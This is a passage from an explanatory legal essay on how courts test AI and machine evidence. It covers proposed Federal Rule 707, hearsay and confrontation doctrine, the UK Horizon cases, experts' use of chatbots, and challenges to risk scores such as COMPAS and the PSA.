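In Anderson's case, an expert testified to explain and defend TrueAllele's result, so the court could test it under Rule 702. A conclusion from software can also reach a court with nobody to defend it. Suppose a police officer runs a security camera image through a face recognition program and testifies that the program matched it to the defendant. The officer does not know how the program compares faces or how often it is wrong.

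US evidence law has several categories for this testimony. The choice between them decides what the prosecution has to show and what the defence can do in response:

| If the court treats the match as | The party offering it must show | The opponent can |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | That the method, and its use in this case, are more likely than not reliable | Ask for a hearing on reliability and cross-examine the expert |
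| Hearsay | That an exception to the hearsay rule applies | Keep it out if none applies, or attack the credibility of its source |
| An instrument reading | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that the process gives accurate results | Try to persuade the jury that the reading is wrong |

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so courts have mostly held that a machine's output is not hearsay. The defence could therefore make a hearsay objection if the officer repeated a neighbor's opinion that the man in the picture was the defendant, but not if the officer repeated the program's result.

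That leaves authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does. Critics think the rule confuses authentication with reliability. But abolishing it could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence, according to a 2025 memo to the federal rule-makers discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

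### The gap in Rule 702

Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 covers AI when an expert uses it to reach a conclusion. The rule does not clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button", or when a party relies on Rule 902(13), which accepts a written certificate in place of live testimony about how a computer produced a record. Such a certificate shows that the output is authentic but does not show that it is correct.

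Another rule stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialized knowledge, but the officer can answer that the opinion came from the program. Perversely, a party may avoid the reliability hearing it would face with a qualified expert by instead calling someone who knows nothing about the software.

According to Williams (2026), the Justice Department believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that a new rule would address a speculative future need. A judge could read Rule 702 that way, but its text governs the testimony of a witness who qualifies as an expert, so a party that calls no expert can reasonably argue that the rule does not apply. The opposing party should not have to prove that Rule 702 applies just to get a hearing.

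### Proposed Rule 707 and its critics

The committee tried to close the gap with a draft Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, the evidence had to meet Rule 702's requirements whenever that rule would govern the same conclusion from a witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Even then, Furman told the committee that oversees all the federal rules, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

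The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The comments came from opposing sides of civil litigation, including the American Association for Justice, which mostly represents plaintiffs' lawyers (*Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence*, 2026), and Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets and limited government, pointed out that the phrase literally covers any computer printout. But the rule would not reach a printed email, because it would apply only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated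 conclusions" instead. That wording is better because the machine's conclusion is what makes the evidence hard to test.

The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably backfire by encouraging unreliable evidence. Some commenters worried that it would help parties use AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." Roth's point is stronger, although a judge who now hesitates to admit such evidence might take an express procedure as permission.

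Commenters also disagreed about timing. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) asked the committee to pause because the technology is changing so quickly, even though the rule would often protect its members' clients.

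Testimony in the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) packet objected to borrowing the standards of Rule 702, because judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. But under separate standards, the same output would face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did, so parties could choose whichever was easier.

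### The redraft of May 2026

The committee's redraft covers "a product of artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and it states the requirements in full. The party offering the evidence must establish that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Ordinarily, this requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof of the last three requirements. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice and so a fair chance to respond.

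The rule no longer exempts simple instruments, so its scope depends more on the definition of artificial intelligence. That definition, which the committee took from a 2020 Act of Congress, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes a thermostat. It might also exclude DNA software, because a likelihood ratio concerns a past event and is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision. The accompanying note refers to systems that draw inferences from existing data, which would include DNA software, but those words are not in the rule.

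The committee did not publish the redraft for comment, deciding to consult technologists and lawyers first at a meeting that LexVisio (2026) dates to October 15, 2026. The meeting was also to consider whether the rule is necessary at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Rule 707 now looks unlikely to advance soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of burdens on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and disagreement over how to define AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest date for any version more than three years away.

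### What a judge would look at

The redraft's note is still useful to an opponent, because a lawyer can raise the same questions under Rule 702 today. Under the note, the judge would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. In the officer's case, good results on passport photographs would be weak evidence of how accurate the system is on dim pictures taken from above.

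The judge would also review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. This matters most when the developer updates the software often or runs it on the developer's own servers. If the developer has replaced the version that produced the match, the defence may be unable to repeat the search, and tests of the new version may not apply to the old one.

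The judge would also consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for instance through research licenses. Finally, the judge would ask whether the opponent knows enough about how and why the process works, including the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose.

This would give an opponent more than the Third Circuit required in Anderson's case, where it held that external review is not legally necessary. But the note only lists factors to consider, so a developer could refuse all independent access and still persuade a judge that the output is reliable. It would be better to require access whenever the developer's own tests are the main proof, because an opponent has most reason to doubt those tests.

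### Validation in place of an explanation

Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular result. In 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan saw this as a reason for a new rule. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him as saying that the lack of a witness who can explain such a system "doesn't mean it's not reliable" but prevents the traditional *Daubert* analysis.

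According to the note, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not proved the method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the machine and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Parties offering output from neural networks would probably rely on this exception routinely.

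Relying on performance instead of an explanation is reasonable in principle, and courts already do it with drug-detection dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's good record in controlled tests can justify trusting its alert, although nobody can say exactly what the dog smelled. But that case was about whether police had grounds for a search, which takes much less evidence than a conviction.

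Validation can show that a method works, but it is weaker evidence that the method worked in a particular case. Even a large study on very similar pictures cannot show that the officer uploaded the wrong file. An explanation of the result might expose that mistake, so a party that cannot give one should at least have to produce closely matched tests and the records of the search in question.

Under the redraft, the expert who satisfies the judge does not have to appear before the jury. The note acknowledges that this makes the output harder to attack, because the opponent has nobody to cross-examine. It suggests that the opponent could present data, expert testimony or inconsistent results, and that the judge could warn the jury not to assume that a machine is reliable. This shifts much of the cost to the opponent, who may have to hire an expert because the other side chose not to call one.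 It would be fairer to require the offering party's expert to testify at trial if the opponent asks.

### Treating the machine as a speaker

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the current rules do not clearly bar a police officer or victim from telling the jury that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, the defence could object without first having to show anything about how ChatGPT works.

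This would not exclude every AI statement. A party could still offer a chatbot's message only to show how somebody reacted to it, because that is not a hearsay use. Courts could apply the exception for routine business records to automated logs. A judge applying the residual exception, which covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, would probably ask about validation, much as under Rule 707. Other exceptions would make little sense for software, such as the one for excited utterances, which rests on the theory that a startled person has no time to invent a lie.

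The committee thinks the hearsay rule is probably unsuitable because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection is not decisive, because the rule also determines which statements by dead people a court may hear, and they cannot be cross-examined either. A more practical difficulty is that Bellin, like the committee, needs a definition that distinguishes AI from a thermometer.

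Roth set out a broader theory in "Machine Testimony" (2017), arguing that some machines are more than tools because they convey claims that the jury must decide whether to believe. These claims can mislead for reasons that resemble a human witness's faults. A designer may have built the program to favor one side, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyze the data badly. Cross-examining the person who ran the program reveals few of these problems.

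Roth therefore looks for other ways to impeach a machine, meaning to attack its credibility. These include getting access to the software before trial, questioning its designers, and using its earlier outputs the way a lawyer would use a witness's contradictory statements. If the defence crops the security picture slightly and the program then picks a different person, a jury can understand the problem without knowing how neural networks work. The defence needs access to the same version of the program to run this test.

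### The right to confront a witness

Criminal defendants in the United States also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. If someone does not testify at trial, prosecutors generally cannot use that person's testimonial statement, roughly one made to provide evidence for a prosecution, unless the person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

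In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested the drugs in Jason Smith's case no longer worked at the laboratory. Another analyst read her notes and report, then testified to what the state called his independent opinion that the items were illegal drugs. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution was using her statements for their truth, because they supported his opinion only if they were true. It left Arizona's courts to decide whether her statements were testimonial.

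This protects a defendant from a substitute witness who passes on another person's findings, but it gives much less protection against a machine's output. Federal appeals courts have generally held that raw machine output is not a statement by a human witness, so the defendant has no witness to confront. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court rejected the argument that TrueAllele's source code was itself a witness. Perlin had testified, and the defence had been able to cross-examine him.

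*Smith* may still help a defendant where an absent person made choices that affected the output. If an analyst recorded that a DNA mixture had three contributors and a colleague testifies in her place, the defence can argue that it has a right to question her about that number. If the program chooses the number itself, the defence largely loses that argument. The constitutional protection shrinks as laboratories automate more of their work, even though a wrong number would harm the defendant just as much whether the analyst or the program chose it.

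### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

English law starts from nearly the opposite position to Rule 707. Courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 Act required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, had advised that most computer errors are easy to notice or result from data entry mistakes.

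The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, shows the problem with this. Its faults could create a shortfall in a branch's accounts that looked the same as theft. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, used Horizon data in cases against more than 900 people. To rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, a defendant needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults before a court sent her to prison in 2010, while she was pregnant.

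A High Court judge found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption was only part of the cause, since the Post Office also failed in its duty to investigate and disclose problems. But the presumption made that failure much more damaging, because a court that is told of no faults assumes there are none.

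In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It suggested exempting from the change evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. That exemption has the same problem as Rule 707, because a breathalyser also uses software to turn a measurement into a result. A simpler reform would be to withhold the presumption from any party that has not disclosed the system's known faults and error logs. Ordinary records would remain easy to use, and defendants would get the information that Misra needed.

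### Experts who consult chatbots

An expert who relies on a chatbot can be cross-examined, but may not know how the chatbot produced its answer. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in a New York court, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of the trust's losses but could not remember the prompt or say which sources Copilot had used.

The judge tried a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers, asking what $250,000 in an index fund would have grown to from the end of 2004 to January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. They differ by only about 0.3 percent, which would hardly affect the size of an award. The more serious problem was that the expert had kept no record of the query, so nobody could check it. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts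 should hold a hearing on its reliability.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law that prohibits election deepfakes. Its expert on misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, had used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by the declaration's substance, but the federal judge excluded it because the false citations had destroyed his credibility. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes court responses to AI errors in expert reports that range from a mild admonishment to exclusion. Invented citations are among the easiest of these errors to catch, since an opponent only has to look them up.

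Consulting a chatbot does not necessarily discredit an expert's opinion. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes a product liability case about an axe whose head was allegedly too weakly attached. After finishing his report, the plaintiff's expert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head to its handle. A federal court in New York allowed his testimony. This seems right, because he had completed his reasoning before he asked, and the defendant could challenge that reasoning without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

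The opposite happened in a Texas lawsuit over an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, which killed three people. The manufacturer 3M, one of the defendants, paid an engineer $90,000 for a 30-page report. During his deposition, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked about a document that looked AI-generated. The questioning stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). In one prompt, he asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at.

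CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report. The jury awarded survivors more than $61 million. The logs may not have decided the case, because ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026) describes the award as only the latest multimillion-dollar verdict against 3M over the explosion.

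The logs still gave the plaintiffs a written record of an expert asking for a particular conclusion, which opponents rarely get. The plaintiffs did not need to know how ChatGPT had produced its answers, or whether any reasons it gave were the real ones. In other cases, an expert may have deleted the conversations or, in federal civil cases, could argue that a rule protecting drafts of expert reports covers them.

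## Can a person challenge a risk score used by a judge or public body?

Judges and officials mostly use risk scores outside trials, to set bail, choose sentences, decide on parole or pick welfare claimants to investigate. Rule 702 usually does not apply at these stages. A person disputing a score therefore has to rely on constitutional rights or statutes about how public bodies handle information.

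### What does "high risk" mean?

The developer of a recidivism score starts with the records of people whom courts or prisons have released. The records show each person's age, earlier convictions and similar features, and whether police arrested the person again within a set period, often two years. The developer then finds the weights for these features that best predict rearrest. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, concludes that most use older statistical methods such as logistic regression, not machine learning.

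The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use for bail decisions, can be calculated by hand. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history, and its developers published the weights. On the scale for new criminal activity, a person gets 3 points for having another charge pending, 2 for being under 23 and 1 for an earlier misdemeanor conviction. Someone with all three has 6 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. If the pending charge belongs to somebody else with the same name, the total falls to 3 points and the score to 3.

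COMPAS scores rank people against a comparison group. A score of 8 means the person's total is higher than about 70 percent of the group's totals, and scores from 8 to 10 count as high risk. The high-risk label does not indicate a specific rate of reoffending. For example, if 10 percent of the comparison group reoffend, and two thirds of those who reoffend scored 8 or higher, only about 22 percent of the people labeled high risk reoffend.

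A "high risk" score means that people with similar scores were rearrested more often than others. A person can receive one without having committed the kind of offense it predicts. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes the state's corrections department as saying that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offense.

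### Wrong inputs, poor models and group rates

A wrong input is the easiest fault to prove, but the person also has to show that it mattered. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after the parole board turned him down in 2016. Because the COMPAS weights were secret, he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. If the board had used the PSA, whose weights are public, he could have quickly recalculated the score himself.

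A defendant rarely has the data on many people needed to show that a model predicts badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. When one person who reoffended was compared with one who did not, the tools had given the higher score to the person who reoffended 64% to 73% of the time. Few validation studies report calibration, which a judge relies on when reading a score as a probability. Most studies also measure reoffending by arrests or convictions, so a model can accurately predict who will be caught and still mislead a judge about who will offend.

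A person can also accept the inputs and the model but argue that a group's rate is a poor guide to an individual. One version of this argument misuses the margin of error. If half of a group reoffends in a sound study, 50 percent is a reasonable forecast for a member about whom the judge knows only the model's inputs. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke gave each member of such a group a range from 5 to 95 percent, by setting the sample size to one in a standard formula for the margin of error around a rate. This was a mistake, because the estimate comes from everyone in the study, so the sample size should be the number of people studied.

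The judge usually knows more than that, which allows a better version. Suppose 60 percent of people with a defendant's score reoffend, but only 35 percent of those who have also completed drug treatment. If she has completed it and the model ignores treatment, 35 percent is the better figure. She needs evidence about the narrower group, though. Saying that every person is unique would count equally against a judge's prediction from experience. (Whether even the right rate should count against her is the problem of bare statistical evidence again.)

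### What Loomis could dispute

The COMPAS report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any mistakes in them, and the Wisconsin court relied on this to reject his main due process claim that a secret formula denied him a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis had the same report as his judge, whereas the judge in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw.

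That comparison addresses a complaint about the inputs but not one about the model. The judge could not check the formula either, and giving both sides the same unexplained score does not make it accurate.

Neither side in the case could prove how COMPAS used gender, because its developer, Northpointe, kept the method secret. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court nevertheless held that using gender promotes accuracy. That may be true of risk scores in general, since men reoffend more often than women, but the court could not know whether COMPAS used gender in a way that made its scores more accurate.

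Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. The court agreed that a score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, but thought a judge could properly weigh it alongside other facts. To keep judges from giving it too much weight, the court required written warnings in every presentence report with a COMPAS score. Besides the secret weighting and the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, they cover four points:

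- The scores rest on group data.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

*Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article on the case, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The warnings are a poor substitute for a challenge because they give the defendant no way to get the score lowered. Every defendant's report carries the same text, whether the score is right or wrong. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk of minority offenders does not learn by how much, or whether it did so for this defendant.

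Loomis's own case also suggests that warnings have limited effect. His presentence report already said that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge cited the scores anyway and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

Two justices wrote separately about the limits of the ruling. Chief Justice Roggensack said that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though a defendant has no way to check which a judge has done. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe explaining the tool.

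Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A defendant whose score had clearly changed the sentence would have had a stronger case than Loomis did.

### Challenges that succeeded

Teachers in Houston got further with their challenge than Loomis did, although they risked losing their jobs rather than their liberty. Their school district paid a software company, SAS, to score each teacher by comparing pupils' test results with predicted ones. Courthouse News reported that the district had set a goal of dismissing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS withheld its algorithms from both the teachers and the district.

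In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go ahead. He wrote that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that the teachers could not find out because they had no means of recalculating their own scores. He did not think SAS had to give up its trade secrets, but he reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret formula for such decisions if it cannot combine the formula with a fair procedure.

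The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. According to the American Federation of Teachers, no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The case never reached a final judgment, so it binds no other court. It also helped the teachers that a score could be the reason for a dismissal, whereas a sentencing judge can always give other reasons for a sentence.

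Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner in Canada, challenged the prison service's use of psychological and statistical tools to assess him because nobody had established that they were valid for Indigenous people. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that the service had breached this duty. The service had known of the concern about validity since 2000, but research on the tools' use with Indigenous prisoners was still missing.

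Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him, or even about Indigenous prisoners generally. That is the main advantage of a duty to check, because only the prison service had the data needed to test the tools. The court rejected his constitutional claims and issued only a declaration that the service had broken the law, which did not change any of his scores.

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not publish the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behavior. It also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life, although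 it accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that the lack of transparency weighed especially heavily against the government.

Outsiders, including the court, had no way to verify how SyRI worked. The court found a risk, which nobody could rule out, that SyRI discriminated against people in the poor neighborhoods where the government used it, but did not find that it had done so. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the same uncertainty put the person with the score at a disadvantage.

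In February 2025, in a case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it applied to a person's data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see. This right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so it may not help a defendant whose judge weighs a score with other facts.

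### Can a score be fair to two groups?

In May 2016, two months before the *Loomis* decision, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters had obtained the scores through a public records request and checked who reoffended within two years. Treating medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, they found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
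|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the data. ProPublica emphasized the false positives and false negatives and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows.

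The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in 2017 with an identity. Write *p* for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Among *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

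FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, although the tool performs equally well for both groups on the other two measures. Adjusting the tool can move the difference to another measure but cannot remove it unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool flags nobody wrongly.

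An opponent can use the identity to check a developer's figures. If the developer says that the PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate are all equal across groups with different base rates, at least one figure is wrong. If it publishes the base rate, the PPV and the false negative rate, the opponent can calculate the false positive rate. An agency that calls a tool fair also has to say which error rates it chose to equalize, and why those matter most for the decision.

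The identity does not prove that the tool was wrong about a particular person or that a gap is unlawful, but it does not justify every gap either. If the white defendants in Broward County had had the same PPV and false negative rate as the black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27 percent. The difference in base rates therefore explains most, but not all, of the gap between the actual rates of 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

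A person can also challenge the base rates. If half of each group in the example reoffended, but police caught every offender in group A and only three in five in group B, the records would still show base rates of 50 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. A developer who attributed that gap to different rates of offending would be wrong, because differences in policing would have caused it.

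Later studies have not settled how well these tools work across racial groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools generally about as predictive for each group, although three studies found them less predictive for defendants of color. The review used the same kind of measure as Northpointe, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that comparing error rates might have led to a different assessment.

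### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured it in 2020 using ProPublica's COMPAS data. They found the most accurate model of a simple kind, then searched for other models that were at most 1 percent less accurate. One of these gave a different prediction from the most accurate model for over 17 percent of people. Across all the models, the prediction for 44 percent of people depended on which model the developer chose.

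Someone in that 44 percent can argue that the label is arbitrary. The developer often cannot justify choosing one model over another by its accuracy. A test on 6,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead may be luck. Both models also use the same facts about the defendant, so no fact about her explains why she is high risk under one and low risk under the other.

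One reply is that the researchers searched for the greatest possible disagreement, so two models built in the ordinary way would probably conflict less often. Another is that many of the people affected are close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50 percent, two models that give a defendant 49 and 51 percent produce conflicting labels, though their forecasts hardly differ. Both replies are fair, so the developer should report the probability and the range that similarly accurate models give. A range of 49 to 51 percent would answer the objection, but a range of 30 to 65 percent would support it.

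Human judges disagree too, and chance often decides which of them hears a case, so a score may be no more arbitrary than the decision it replaces. But a judge has to give reasons, which a defendant can challenge on appeal. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is not wrong in itself, but becomes seriously wrong when the same algorithm shuts a person out everywhere. Their argument applies to a tool like COMPAS, which Wisconsin adopted statewide. A statewide model can give the same person the same arbitrary label at bail, at sentencing and under supervision, whereas a strict judge affects only the cases in one courtroom.

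### What judges do with the scores

Wisconsin law assumes that judges can treat a score as one factor among many. Researchers have tested how judges use the PSA, starting with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the PSA if the case number ended in an even digit. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment.

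Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because cases were randomly assigned, the share of people who would be rearrested on a signature bond should be about the same with and without the PSA. So if one group has more rearrests after signature bonds, it must have correspondingly fewer correct decisions to require bail.

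By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the PSA and 76 percent with it. The decisions were not significantly more accurate with the PSA. Always following the recommendation would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been rearrested. Decisions by Llama 3, a large language model, were also less accurate than the judge's.

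The 2025 paper uses interim data and presents its results as an illustration of a method. The trial's final report is better evidence of the effect, and its results are consistent with the paper's. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that 28 percent of people were rearrested for new crimes when the judge had the PSA and 27 percent when the judge did not, which was not a statistically significant difference. The PSA did change some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, it reduced the use of signature bonds from 58 to 45 percent of cases. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

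Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would behave differently because of bail.

This second explanation gives defendants another way to object. A risk score forecasts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but the judge needs to know what difference intervening would make. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, distinguish people who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, people who would be rearrested either way, people whom cash bail would stop from offending, and people whom it would lead to offend. Cash bail helps only with the third group, and a high score does not show that a defendant belongs to it. She can therefore accept the score and still argue that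 it is no reason to require bail.

Imai and colleagues also report on a larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. The judges there decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer, and were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In 52.7 percent of the cases without the PSA, they required cash bail when the recommendation would have been release. With the PSA, the figure was still 46.1 percent. In Dane County, when judges and recommendations differed, the recommendations were usually harsher. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning PSA scores into recommendations, so following them can make decisions more lenient in one county and harsher in another.

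Most judges do not seem to improve on a score when they override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in one US city between 2016 and 2020. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. The sample had only 62 judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address does little to predict misconduct. The stronger judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges.

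This does not contradict the results from Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendations. The two places used different algorithms, and a tool that ranks people well can still produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is too low.

Overrides can also bring back the bias that scores were supposed to reduce. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice correlated with longer sentences for black defendants. Electoral pressure also affects whether judges follow a tool's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

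A recommendation can influence a judge even when the underlying forecast stays the same. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges had received risk predictions without recommendations until June 2011, and found that adding recommendations had its own effect. This makes it harder to accept a judge's later assurance, like the one given in Loomis's case, that a score made no difference. All these studies measure averages, so none could show whether COMPAS changed Loomis's sentence. A court could get closer to an answer by having the judge record a provisional sentence before opening the risk report.

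## What reasons must a lender give for a credit score, and can the applicant use them?

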